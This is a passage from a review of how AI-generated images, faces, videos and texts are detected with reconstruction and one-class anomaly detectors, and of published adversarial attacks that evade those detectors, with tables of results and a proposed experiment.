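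AEROBLADE was tested on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven models: three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of Midjourney, and Kandinsky. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught between 96% and 99.9% of each model's images. But it needs the right autoencoder. The one from Stable Diffusion 1 gave an average precision of 0.992 on images from version 1.1 but only 0.777 on images from version 2.1. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but Stable Diffusion 2's worked almost perfectly on Midjourney's images, probably because the two autoencoders are similar.

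### Plain backgrounds and unfamiliar generators

Any autoencoder can copy a blank wall well, even in a real photograph. *HFI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the ten photographs that AEROBLADE copied best with the ten Stable Diffusion images that it copied worst. The average error was 0.003 for the photographs and 0.029 for the fakes, so AEROBLADE wrongly rated these photographs as more likely to be fake than the Stable Diffusion images.

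Their detector, HFI, subtracts the error of a slightly blurred version *F*(*x*) of the same picture:

HFI(*x*) = *d*(*x*, *D*(*E*(*x*))) − *d*(*F*(*x*), *D*(*E*(*F*(*x*)))).

A plain background adds about as much to the first term as to the second, so it mostly cancels out and leaves the fine detail. The average for the ten fakes fell from 0.029 to −0.011, so their blurred versions were, on average, harder to copy than the originals. On GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.935 for AEROBLADE to 0.977 for HFI. HFI scored much lower on DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Firefly (0.43, 0.65 and 0.58, where guessing would give about 0.5), whose makers have not released an autoencoder for it to use.

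*A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes RDD, a later detector from the same group. The first of its two parts takes an image's HFI score and subtracts half the HFI score of the same image rotated by 90 degrees. A generator's autoencoder reconstructs a fake noticeably worse after this rotation, and the effect is smaller for photographs.

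The second part uses the diffusion network. It adds a little noise to the picture's latent, measures how well the network identifies that noise, and compares the result with that for a rotated latent. The network was trained on photographs, so it should identify the noise well in genuine images and badly in fakes from unrelated generators. This part therefore draws its boundary around genuine images, whereas the first part draws it around fakes. RDD multiplies the first score by the square of the second. The table gives the AUC on two benchmarks.

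| Score | GenImage, mostly latent diffusion | LSUN-Bedroom, mostly other generators |
|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | 0.932 | 0.476 |
| RDD, image part only | 0.969 | 0.464 |
| RDD, latent part only | 0.667 | 0.963 |
| RDD, both parts | 0.981 | 0.940 |

AEROBLADE's figure depends heavily on the set-up. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, rebuilt it with a single autoencoder and ran it on 1,500 GenImage pictures. The AUC was between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the network inside LPIPS and on how they fitted the pictures to the autoencoder. With one version of LPIPS, cropping the pictures at their original resolution instead of resizing them first lowered the AUC for the generator BigGAN from 0.911 to 0.528 but raised it for Midjourney from 0.834 to 0.989. An operator who doesn't know which generator made a picture can't tell which setting to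 use.

### Leaving the fake region

To evade these detectors, a forger only has to make an image harder to reconstruct. In the worked example with circles, the detector that enclosed the fakes was the easiest to evade, and the set of images a decoder can produce is much thinner than a circle. Changing the two-pixel fake from (100, 100) to (97, 103) raises its reconstruction error from 0 to 4.2, and changing it to (90, 110) gives it the same error as the photograph.

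AEROBLADE can classify an image as real even if it looks nothing like a photograph. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave it images of pure random noise, and it classified all of them as real.

A forger who generates an image with Stable Diffusion on their own computer also has everything needed for the attack, because Stable Diffusion includes the autoencoder that AEROBLADE would use to check the image. One argument for narrow detectors, that the attacker may lack the data behind the defender's model, therefore doesn't apply here.

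In August 2026 a team at Ruhr University Bochum, including two of AEROBLADE's three designers, tested how easy the escape is. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, took 300 fakes from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 genuine photographs. They altered only the fakes, in 20 small steps, and wrote two attacks. The first looks for a perturbation *η* that moves the latent as far as possible, by maximising

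‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x* + *η*)‖.

The second increases the reconstruction error directly, by maximising

LPIPS(*x* + *η*, *D*(*E*(*x* + *η*))).

With a single autoencoder, the second quantity is essentially AEROBLADE's score, but neither attack was adapted to HFI or RDD. The same altered images were used to test AEROBLADE, HFI and the image part of RDD. When each brightness change was capped at 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below for all three detectors. The photographs were unaltered, so a typical altered fake was at least as hard to copy as a typical photograph. RDD was slightly more resistant than HFI, and HFI was more resistant than AEROBLADE.

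The attack works even when the attacker doesn't know which autoencoder the defender uses. Demchenko and colleagues prepared fakes against the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux alone, and these still fooled detectors that used the others, though detection usually suffered most when the autoencoders matched. Replacing LPIPS in the second attack with a plain squared difference between pixels weakened it considerably, but it still worked against every set-up except HFI and RDD with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder alone.

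Compression and blur, which images often undergo online, did not restore the detectors' performance. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, slightly improved detection of the altered fakes because it weakened the perturbation. Stronger compression harmed detection more than it weakened the perturbation, and blur had a similar effect.

The second attack was more effective but easier to see. With perturbations capped at 3/255, the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered image was about 0.38 for the second attack and 0.24 for the first. Demchenko and colleagues describe the first as reasonably imperceptible and the second as "more apparent", but their summary calls the perturbations imperceptible without qualification.

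One result favours detectors that draw a boundary around genuine images. Demchenko and colleagues also ran the latent part of RDD on 100 Midjourney images. It did no better than guessing on the unaltered fakes, because the diffusion network handled them as easily as photographs. It detected the fakes better as the perturbation grew, because the perturbation pushed them away from what the network had learned. The latent part raised RDD's overall score considerably under the first attack and much less under the second. Neither attack tried to keep the latent score normal, so an adaptive attack on the full RDD might undo this gain.

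The study was small, and if each AUC rests on 100 fakes and 100 photographs, values near 0.5 are uncertain by about 0.08 either way. That hardly affects the conclusion that the detectors failed, but it makes their ranking less reliable. Demchenko and colleagues expect attacks to be weaker when the forger uses a proprietary generator and cannot get its autoencoder. But their Midjourney images suggest that withholding the autoencoder can offer little protection, since a public one was similar enough to Midjourney's both to detect the images and to disguise them.

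### Classifiers trained on the error

Some detectors train a two-class classifier on the reconstruction error instead of comparing the error with a threshold. DIRE runs a diffusion model backwards to find the noise that would have produced the image, runs it forwards to make a copy from that noise, and gives the classifier the difference between the image and the copy. LaRE² adds noise to the image's latent once and measures the diffusion network's error in predicting that noise. Its classifier receives both the image and this error.

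Such classifiers can learn differences unrelated to whether an image is generated. When Ricker and colleagues ran DIRE's published version, it labelled almost every image as generated, including real ones. They suspect that the errors of real images had been stored as JPEG files and those of fakes in a lossless format, so the classifier learned to tell the file types apart.

In April 2026, Jiang, Yi and colleagues trained their own versions of DIRE and LaRE² and attacked them along with AEROBLADE. They tested on images from four generators, using 5,000 photographs and 5,000 fakes per test. Before the attack, all three detectors worked reliably, and DIRE was nearly perfect on the generator whose images it had trained on. An attack with full knowledge of the detector and changes capped at 8/255 reduced every detector's accuracy to almost 0% on all four generators. Random noise of the same size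 did far less harm. On Flux images, it left DIRE about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75%.

An accuracy of 0% means the attack also made the photographs look fake. With AEROBLADE, this is harder than making a fake look real, because an attacker can raise a fake's error without limit but can't lower a photograph's error below zero. When the attack was capped at only 1/255, AEROBLADE kept about 20% accuracy.

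When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind the training data, accuracy fell to between 49% and 52% on average. Jiang and colleagues found that each detector was putting every image into one class rather than guessing. AEROBLADE classified random noise as real, while DIRE, when trained on images from the generator ADM, classified it as fake. If the transferred attacks pushed each detector toward the class it gave to noise, a forger would get every fake past AEROBLADE and none past that version of DIRE, although both would have 50% accuracy.

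They also tested two defences. The first, purification, adds some noise to a suspect image and has the image's own generator remove it, in the hope that this removes the perturbation too. Accuracy on attacked images mostly stayed near 50%. Purification also lowered accuracy on unattacked images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because a photograph that has gone through a generator loses much of the detail that made it hard to reconstruct.

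The second defence was adversarial training, which they could apply only to the two classifiers. The table gives accuracy after this training.

| Generator | DIRE, no attack | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², no attack | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| Flux | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

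Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures to a weak signal. They divided the attack's change to the reconstruction error by the original error. For DIRE the ratio was about 0.9, so the change was almost as large as the original error. LaRE² had lower ratios, and adversarial training worked better when the ratio was lower.

LaRE²'s 90.3% on Flux images is by far the best result here, but its classifier also sees the picture, so ordinary image features may account for some of it. DIRE failed, but it might have done better if Jiang and colleagues had trained it on altered images. To save computing, they trained it on altered reconstruction errors instead, and the real attack may change the errors in ways this shortcut did not cover.

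### Certifying some images and abstaining on the rest

Some months before both attack studies, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, proposed a method that certifies an image as authentic only if a modern generator cannot reproduce it well. It labels all other images "plausibly deniable", without deciding whether they are fakes or genuine photographs that a generator could have made.

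The method runs a generator such as Stable Diffusion 3 backwards from the image to a starting noise and forwards again to a copy. It then combines four measures of similarity between image and copy:

*s* = −0.018 · PSNR + 1.38 · SSIM − 4.06 · (1 − LPIPS) + 8.07 · CLIP,

authenticity index = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.9*s*)).

PSNR compares pixels, SSIM compares local structure, and CLIP compares what the two pictures show. If PSNR is 15, SSIM is 0.4 and LPIPS is 0.5, the index is 0.005 when the copy shows nearly the same thing as the original, with a CLIP similarity of 0.95, and 0.041 when the similarity is only 0.65.

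Hashmi and colleagues chose the weights by computer search to separate real images from fakes as well as possible. Oddly, the weight on 1 − LPIPS is negative, so a copy closer to the original by that measure makes the image score as more authentic. In the second case above, lowering LPIPS from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the index from 0.041 to 0.114. The four measures usually change together, which hides the problem, but an attacker could try to change them separately.

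The threshold for certification was set so that 1% of fakes pass. For Stable Diffusion 3 it was 0.0365. A second threshold, 0.038, lets only 1% of fakes pass after an attack with a cap of 8/255. The two are close, so the attack raised the highest fake scores only a little. Under an attack of the same size, the best of six ordinary two-class detectors fell from 83.9% accuracy to 1.75%. The other five were no more than about 52% accurate before the attack.

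In a further test, an attacker generated 100 images from one prompt and kept the one with the highest index, 0.0148. Attacking that image raised its index only to 0.0154, less than half the value certification requires.

This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers one prompt and one kind of attack. Like the Bochum attack, this one has to make a fake harder to copy for it to pass. Hashmi and colleagues followed the slope of an approximation to the copying process, and an attack can stall if the approximation is poor. Jiang and colleagues later computed the full slope through a similar backwards-and-forwards process, using a method that needs little memory. DIRE, which relies on such a process, was the most fragile detector they tested. Nobody seems to have tried Jiang and colleagues' method on the authenticity index. Hashmi and colleagues claim robustness only against attackers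 with limited computing power, and accept that an attacker with unlimited resources would win.

Because the method is this cautious, it certifies very few images. Hashmi and colleagues collected about 3,000 images from Reddit, treated them all as genuine, and copied them with Stable Diffusion 3. With each of the thresholds they had set for four newer generators, the method certified between 55 and 79 images, leaving more than 97% undecided. With the threshold for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, it certified 1,116, but the copies still came from Stable Diffusion 3, so this number doesn't show how many images the older model would have failed to reproduce.

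Certificates can also be less reliable than a 1% error rate suggests, because so few genuine images receive one. Among 1,000 genuine images like those from Reddit and 1,000 fakes, the method would certify about 22 of the genuine images and 10 of the fakes, so nearly a third of the certificates would be wrong. If only one image in a hundred were fake, about one certificate in 200 would be wrong.

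## What makes evasion costly: the cases compared

The detectors for photographs, videos, satellite images and scans, voices, text and generated images differ in several ways at once, so any difference in how well they resist evasion could have several causes. Only two of the six cases include an adaptive attack on an anomaly detector.

| Case | Modelled class | What the fake must keep | What the attacker can know | Adaptive attack | Outcome |
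|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | Genuine, next to a two-class machine | The edit and the subject | Everything | Yes | Always succeeded, at 1.6 to 2.7 times the squared error |
| Videos of one public figure | Genuine | The person's likeness and the false words | The footage and the list of measurements | No | Beat general detectors against an attack built for another detector |
| Satellite images and scans | Genuine | The added object, or the gap where one was | The images and some of the code | No | Good on many forgeries, near chance on some removed tumours |
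| Cloned voices | Genuine, usually with fakes in training | The words and the speaker's sound | The designs and most training data | Only on a two-class detector | That detector's error rose from 11.0% to 37.2% on celebrity clips |
| Machine-written text | Machine-written | The meaning | The designs, and sometimes the reference texts | No | AUC of 0.947 against fixed disguises |
| Images checked by reconstruction | One generator family's output | What the picture shows | The autoencoder itself | Yes | AUC mostly 0.5 or lower |

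Whether a detector was evaded doesn't show how much distortion the evasion required. The attacks that got past the photograph system caused an average squared error of at most 0.60. An attack on a reconstruction detector with a cap of 3 brightness steps can cause an error of up to 9 if it moves every pixel by the full amount, so the detectors that failed outright may have required more distortion to evade. But Barni and colleagues stopped their attack as soon as an image passed, whereas Demchenko and colleagues let theirs use the whole allowance. Distortion is comparable only between designs that face the same attack on the same items.

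### Which class the detector encloses

In theory, a forger finds it harder to get a fake inside a region drawn around genuine items than to get it outside a region drawn around fakes. The reconstruction detectors fit this, since they draw the region around a generator's output and small changes defeat them. The best evidence comes from RDD, which has one half that draws a region around generated images and another that draws one around photographs. On the same altered images, the first half failed while the second became better at catching the fakes, though neither attack was designed to fool the second half.

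Another comparison in the photograph experiment gives the theory less support. After the attack on the whole system, 1% of the enlarged, 20% of the median-filtered and 23% of the contrast-enhanced images also got past the genuine-only machine. The machine that encloses edited images failed to recognise 9%, 21% and 14%. It was therefore much easier to evade than the genuine-only machine with enlarged images, about as easy with median-filtered ones, and harder with contrast-enhanced ones.

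The attack targeted neither machine, so these escapes are accidental. The result also depends on tuning. Barni and colleagues put a heavier penalty on missed edits, which shrinks the region around genuine images but enlarges the one around edited images, so a fake has to move farther to leave it. In the worked example, a fake at (4,0) had to move 3 units to enter the genuine circle but only 1 to leave the circle around the fakes. If the defender widens the second circle to a radius of 2.5, the forger has to move at least 2.5 units, nearly as far as to enter the genuine circle. Unmodified fakes from the new generator at (0,4) still fall outside the wider circle and pass as genuine.

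The case for enclosing the genuine class is therefore stronger, but doing so isn't always possible. Zeng and colleagues got an AUC of 0.696 when they enclosed human writing and 0.938 when they enclosed machine writing. How well enclosing the genuine class works depends on how varied that class is.

### How wide a class can be

Natural photographs are probably too broad a class for anomaly detection to work well. In *CLIP-Flow*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to detect AI-generated images by learning from natural photographs alone. They first tested ten existing anomaly detection methods on 19 collections of fakes. Average precision was between 43% and 64%, where guessing gives about 50%.

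Their own model did no better at first. It takes a list of features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and reduces it to 128 numbers, *z*. A normalizing flow, a network whose every step can be reversed, then maps *z* to a point *u* so that the points for the training images follow a bell curve. Because the mapping is reversible, the model can compute how probable the original features are:

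log *p*(*z*) = log *p*(*u*) + log |det *J*|,

where *J* records how much the mapping stretches space around *z*. An improbable image gets a high suspicion score. After training on 7,200 natural photographs, the model's average precision was 54% and its accuracy 52.9%. On three sets of images from the generator Glide, its precision was only about 35%, which means that it tended to rate the fakes as more typical than the photographs.

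Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons: natural photographs are too diverse for the model to capture, and a model trained without anomalies can't learn which differences matter. They therefore made "proxy images" by deleting some of the low frequencies from natural photographs, which removes part of the broad shapes and shading. They then trained the flow to give these images a low probability, still without using any AI-generated images.

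| Training data | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 54.2% | 52.9% |
| Proxy images only | 93.9% | 84.9% |
| Both | 95.6% | 87.3% |

The new design generalised well to four more recent generators. The version trained only on proxy images had an average precision of 90% to 97% on them, compared with 62% to 86% for a two-class detector that also used CLIP. But the change removed the need to draw a closed region around genuine photographs, which was supposed to make evasion hard. The proxy-only version learns what spoiled pictures look like and never sees an intact one, and the third version separates two classes, one of them artificial.

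The result also depends on guessing the right kind of damage to apply to the photographs used as proxies. Average precision was 76% with smoothed photographs and 87% with noisy ones. Yuan and colleagues compared these options on the same 19 collections they used for their headline figures, which slightly inflates the best option's score. They report no attempts to evade the detector.

### Faces, a class of middling width

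Faces vary less than photographs in general but more than one politician's videos. Some one-class models of faces learn from real images alone, but two recent ones also rely on artificial fakes. *DiffFake* (Stamnas and Sanchez, 2025) first trains an ordinary network to tell real faces from pseudo-deepfakes, made by slightly altering a real face and blending it back into the same picture. It then discards the network's final layer and fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the network's features, using only pairs of frames of the same person from real footage, to learn how a face normally changes between frames.

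They trained on real videos from one collection and tested on four others. The AUC was 0.761 on Celeb-DF, 0.837 on ForgeryNet, 0.910 on DeeperForensics and 0.925 on FaceShifter. They also tried several final stages on the same network, which comes close to isolating the effect of one-class modelling on accuracy.

| Final stage | DeeperForensics | ForgeryNet | FaceShifter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
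| Two-class classifier | 0.855 | 0.798 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Bell curves, single frames | 0.880 | 0.810 | 0.914 | 0.868 |
| Bell curves, pairs of frames | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.925 | 0.891 |
| One-class support vector machine, pairs | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.932 | 0.814 |
| Autoencoder, pairs | 0.706 | 0.781 | 0.914 | 0.800 |

The paper attributes the whole gain from 0.843 to 0.891 to the anomaly detection stage, but about half of it comes from using pairs of frames, which a two-class classifier could also use. The other two one-class methods did worse on average than the plain classifier, so which one-class method is used matters more here than whether the method is one-class or two-class.

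Stamnas and Sanchez also tested compressed videos from two face-swapping programs. The AUCs for the two programs were 0.893 and 0.689, respectively, under light compression, and 0.785 and 0.582 under heavy compression, even though the detector had been retrained on videos compressed to the same degree. They don't report false positive rates, so we don't know how many genuine videos an operator would wrongly flag after an ordinary upload.

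FADNet, published in May 2026, covers both altered and fully generated faces. Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Only Train Once*, train it on 10,000 real faces and 10,000 distorted copies. For each face the network produces two non-negative amounts of evidence, *e*₁ for "genuine" and *e*₀ for "forged", and computes an uncertainty:

*u* = 2 / (*e*₀ + *e*₁ + 2).

It accepts the face if *u* is at most 0.691, meaning the total evidence is at least 0.89. Part of the training pushes both amounts towards zero on the distorted faces, so that fakes should come out as uncertain.

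The average accuracy was 96.6% on fakes absent from training. Accuracy on individual generators ranged from 99.5% to 50.8%, with the lowest score on DeepFloyd IF and 70.8% on e4e, an image-editing method. If half of the test images were genuine, nearly all of the DeepFloyd faces must have passed as genuine. Jiang, Hou and colleagues chose the threshold by testing values on DF40, one of the collections they report results for.

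False positives are a bigger worry. The genuine test faces come from the same collection as the genuine training faces, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how FADNet handles photographs from elsewhere. JPEG compression is one of the distortions labelled as fake in training, yet most genuine photographs online have gone through it. Removing it from training cut average accuracy on DF40 from 95.3% to 78.7%, a bigger drop than removing any of the other three groups of distortions caused. FADNet may partly be detecting compressed pictures, much as the published version of DIRE seems to have done. The paper plots false alarms after ordinary processing but gives no rate.

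A forger could exploit FADNet's decision rule because uncertainty depends only on the total evidence, whichever class it supports. A fake with evidence of 0.2 for "genuine" and 0.1 for "forged" has an uncertainty of 0.87, and FADNet flags it. If the forger raises the evidence for "forged" to 0.8, the uncertainty falls to 0.67 and FADNet accepts the fake. A forger could therefore evade detection by making a fake look either more genuine or more forged. Nobody seems to have tried the second approach.

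A model of a single person is narrower still, but other people's videos may also fall within its region. Cozzolino and colleagues tested whether POI-Forensics could name the person in a video segment by comparing it with 100 reference segments of each candidate and picking the candidate with the closest match. Using only the picture, it was right 75% of the time with ten candidates and 50% with 200. Guessing would be right 10% and 0.5% of the time, so the network has learned a lot about identity. Still, with ten candidates, a quarter of the segments were closer to one of the nine other people than to the right one. Adding the voice raised accuracy to 91% with ten candidates and 73% with 200.

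Narrow models have to be rebuilt for each new source, which is also a risk. Mejri (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Type-Agnostic and Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, notes that a boundary learned from one source doesn't carry over to another. If the defender adapts the model with unlabelled items from the new source, the model may learn to treat the fakes among them as normal. To avoid this, Mejri assumes that fakes are rare and matches only the largest cluster of new items to the old genuine ones. A forger who could flood the new data with fakes would break that assumption.

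All of this concerns accuracy. There is much less evidence that a narrower class is also harder to evade. The clearest example comes from Béthune and colleagues, whose guarantees were far stronger for handwritten 0s and 1s than for 2s and 8s.

### What the forger can't afford to change

A detector is hardest to evade when passing as genuine would make a fake lose something it needs. In Biggio and colleagues' example, a malicious PDF would lose its exploit. None of the six cases has an equally clear equivalent. An edited photograph, a forged airfield and a false tumour don't depend on the fine texture that their detectors measure, and a paraphrase changes a text's words but keeps its meaning.

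Voice detectors that use reference recordings measure something the fake needs, but a good clone already has it. Evasion is harder when the forger's purpose pushes the measured feature away from its genuine values.

The model of Zelenskyy comes nearest to this. A forger wants him to say words he never said, and his mouth, voice and gestures all have to fit those words. Adding gestures and voice to the facial features greatly improved detection of lip-sync fakes, though the test contained very few. Here too the conflict is practical and may not last, because a generator that produced mouth, voice and gestures together could keep them consistent.

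Using two detectors together can create a conflict for the evader that neither creates alone, because changes that fool one may expose the fake to the other. For example, the Malacopula filter helped cloned voices get past speaker verification but left traces that other detectors easily caught.

### What the forger doesn't know

Secrecy made the largest difference in any of the six cases. The combined photograph system stopped every image that Barni and colleagues had prepared against only its two-class part, but none that they had prepared against the whole system.

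Such an advantage is hard to keep. The method for building the Zelenskyy model and the footage it uses are both public. A public autoencoder is a good substitute for Midjourney's private one, and a student has the essays that a teacher would use for comparison. Secrecy is more promising when the genuine data is private, as with a hospital's own scans or a review site's customer reviews. But the research on reference-based detectors doesn't seem to include a test in which the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the reference set, the situation in which private data would help.

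### Why only adaptive tests count

Researchers who work on adversarial examples learned to distrust good results against standard attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten published methods for detecting adversarially altered images by tailoring attacks to each one. One of the ten worked much like an anomaly detector, flagging images whose representation inside the network was far from those of ordinary training images.

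Three years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences. The designers of these defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but those attacks were incomplete. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so running a list of standard attacks can't replace analysing each defence.

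The same thing has happened with detectors of fake faces. *AVA* (2023) hardened a detector by training it on a standard attack with changes of up to 9/255. The hardened detector recognised every fake that this attack had prepared against the original detector, but its accuracy was 0% against the paper's own attack, which makes inconspicuous changes to an image's attributes. Training on the new attack gave 94%, but this figure, like the earlier 100%, measured transfer, because the fakes had been prepared against the original detector. When *AVA* aimed the new attack at the newly hardened detector, evasion took more steps, but the paper considered the increase acceptable.

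Most claims that narrow detectors are robust rest on tests with attacks built for another detector, compression, or unfamiliar generators. Compression degrades an item but isn't designed to fool the detector. In Jiang, Yi and colleagues' test of reconstruction detectors, random noise did far less harm than an attack of the same size. Testing on an unfamiliar generator shows whether a detector has overfitted to old fakes, but the generator's makers weren't trying to beat the detector. An attack built for another detector shows what a forger can do without knowing which detector they face.

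An adaptive test has to cover every part of the detector that influences the decision, which the attacks on RDD did not do. It also has to rule out that the attack failed only because it got stuck. One check is to raise the permitted change until the attack succeeds, as Lau and colleagues did with their drone detectors. If even very large changes fail, the fault is probably in the attack.

Flat scores can make a one-class machine look much harder to evade than it is. The machine for enlarged photographs that was trained only on genuine images used γ = 512, so the similarity to a training image falls from 1 to 0.37 within a distance of 0.044, and to about a billionth at a distance of 0.2. An attack that follows the slope of the score would have almost no slope to follow, so the machine could look unbreakable.

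### An experiment that would separate the causes

*DiffFake* compares one-class and two-class stages on the same network but doesn't attack them, and the photograph study attacks two systems but doesn't isolate the one-class part. Nobody seems to have attacked one-class and two-class stages built on the same network. An experiment to do this could build four detectors from one set of features, such as the 256 numbers that POI-Forensics computes for a face. Two would cover a single politician and two would cover a hundred. In each pair, one detector would train only on genuine footage and the other on the same footage plus fakes.

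The four detectors need equal amounts of genuine training footage and thresholds that give them the same false positive rate on speeches they weren't trained on. Otherwise a detector could look hard to evade only because it flags too many genuine speeches. The researchers would then attack each detector with full knowledge of it and record the smallest change that gets half of the fakes accepted.

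Suppose, using invented figures, that the difficulty of evasion is 1.0 for the broad two-class detector, 1.2 for the broad one-class detector, 1.1 for the narrow two-class detector and 3.0 for the narrow one-class detector. One-class modelling would then multiply the difficulty by 1.2 in the broad domain and by 2.7 in the narrow one, while narrowing the domain would do little for a two-class detector. Most of the gain would therefore come from combining the two. If the last figure were 1.3, neither choice would matter much, and the resistance attributed to narrow anomaly detectors would have to come from the features or from secrecy. Adding a pair of detectors that enclose the fakes would test whether it matters which class is enclosed, and repeating the attacks with a substitute detector built from public footage would show how much secrecy adds.

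Each detector would need several training runs, because Lysikova and colleagues found that the random starting point can matter more than the training objective. Each would also need more than one type of one-class model, because the three in *DiffFake* differed so much.

The size of the change alone is a poor measure of how hard evasion is, because even the largest changes that got images past the combined photograph system were invisible. The experiment should also measure computing time, the number of queries, and whether the altered fake still convinces viewers.

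## What these detectors cannot see

Computer-security researchers were studying the limits of anomaly detectors long before deepfakes existed. An intrusion detector watches a program for signs that a hacker has taken it over. Stide, one of the best-known early designs, came from the University of New Mexico. It records the system calls that a program makes in normal use (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file), stores every short sequence of them, and flags any sequence it has not stored. Like the models of Obama and Zelenskyy, it is built only from genuine examples.

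The New Mexico researchers found by trial that sequences had to be at least six calls long to catch every attack in their data, but nobody knew why. Tan and Maxion's *Why 6?* (2002) explained it with what they called a minimal foreign sequence, one that never occurs in normal use although all its shorter parts do. Suppose the normal record contains ABC in one place and BCD in another, but never ABCD. A detector that examines three calls at a time accepts ABCD because both ABC and BCD are in its store, while one that examines four at a time flags it. The shortest foreign sequence in one of the New Mexico attacks was six calls long, so a detector using shorter sequences would miss it.

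Tan and Maxion tested this by inserting minimal foreign sequences of two to nine items into artificial data and running stide with windows of two to 15 items. Stide caught a sequence if and only if the window was at least as long as the sequence. It also adds up recent mismatches before it raises an alarm, but adjusting that step cannot recover a mismatch that stide never detected. A second detector, which estimated how probable each item was given the ones before it, caught every inserted sequence at every window length. It succeeded because the sequences were built from rare parts, and stide does not distinguish rare stored sequences from common ones.

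Detectors for public figures also examine only two to ten seconds of video at a time. If a video splices genuine sentences into a misleading order, everything but the cuts is real footage, so the detector could at best notice the cuts. Fitting the boundary more tightly helps against accepted regions that contain hardly any genuine items, which Biggio and colleagues called blind spots, but it doesn't help when the stretch of video examined is too short.

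### Attacks shaped to look normal

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied how an attacker could evade pH, a detector built on the same idea as stide. They assumed that the attacker knows how pH works and can approximate its store of normal sequences by examining other computers of the same type, much as a forger can rebuild the Zelenskyy model from public footage.

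The detector records that a program opened a file but not which file, so a harmful request can look the same as a harmless one. Nearly every system call can also serve as padding, because a program can make the call and ignore the result. An attacker can pad a harmful sequence until every short stretch of it also occurs in normal use. Wagner and Soto started from an existing attack that pH detected, replaced the steps that never occur in normal use, and had a program search for suitable padding. After a few hours they had a sequence that would do similar harm without any mismatches.

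They never ran the finished attack against a protected computer, and they studied only one attack on one program, so their result shows that mimicry is possible but not how practical it is. They advised builders to keep the record of normal behaviour "as minimal and precise as possible", which is an early argument for narrow models. However, their own record covered only two days of large downloads on one file-transfer program, and it still left the attacker enough room to mimic normal behaviour.

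Some harmful acts involve no system calls. Wagner and Soto give the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive. pH monitors only system calls, so no amount of tuning would let it detect this change.

### Fakes that fit the model

These detectors also miss false captions, because a caption changes nothing in the footage. For example, the compilation that Full Fact examined includes a genuine clip from Zelenskyy's years as a comic actor. A detector that checks for his face should correctly accept that clip. A real satellite image with the wrong date would also pass, as would a real scan filed under another patient's name.

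A correct "genuine" result could make a false caption more convincing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a paradox in which people trust detectors more as detectors get better. A viewer who learns that software found no tampering may take that as support for the caption, which the software did not check.

Other fakes alter the content but leave the measured features unchanged. Lip-sync fakes, for example, preserve the person's identity and head movements. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out that detectors rely on traces left by altering a real recording, such as a mismatch between the altered soundtrack and the untouched picture. A wholly fabricated video lacks these traces because it has no original.

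Models of one person should suffer less from this, because they compare a video with the person's other videos as well as comparing its parts with each other. But if a generator produced mouth movements, voice and gestures together, the Zelenskyy model could no longer rely on mismatches between them, and could detect the fake only if the generator had not also learned his habits.

### Fakes in the reference set

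A one-class detector learns what is genuine from its examples, so it learns any fake among them as genuine too. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. A careful builder who takes footage from official channels is less likely to include fakes than someone who collects clips of a minor public figure from social media.

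The damage from a fake in the reference set depends on the scoring rule. POI-Forensics compares each segment with the most similar reference segment, so one fake in the set is enough to make other fakes from the same generator look like a match. If the rule averaged over all the references, one fake would hardly change the score.

Fakes in the reference set also loosen the threshold. In the earlier example of a POI-Forensics score, the person's own segments had an average similarity of −40 with a standard deviation of 10, so a segment at −55 looked suspicious. Suppose a tenth of the reference segments are fakes that match the person's other videos poorly, with an average similarity of −80 and the same standard deviation. The overall average then becomes −44 and the standard deviation about 15.6, so the segment's score rises from −1.5 to −0.7 and it passes.

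Documented cases of a poisoned set of genuine recordings are hard to find. The nearest comes from machine-written text, where the contaminated set held fakes, so the error was to flag genuine text rather than to let fakes pass. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a detector that stores everything a language model writes and flags any text with a similar meaning. In the paper's scenario, a malicious teacher asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The model's output goes into the store, and the detector then flags the student's original. The attack worked every time, even though the attacker could not see the store.

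### Genuine content that has changed

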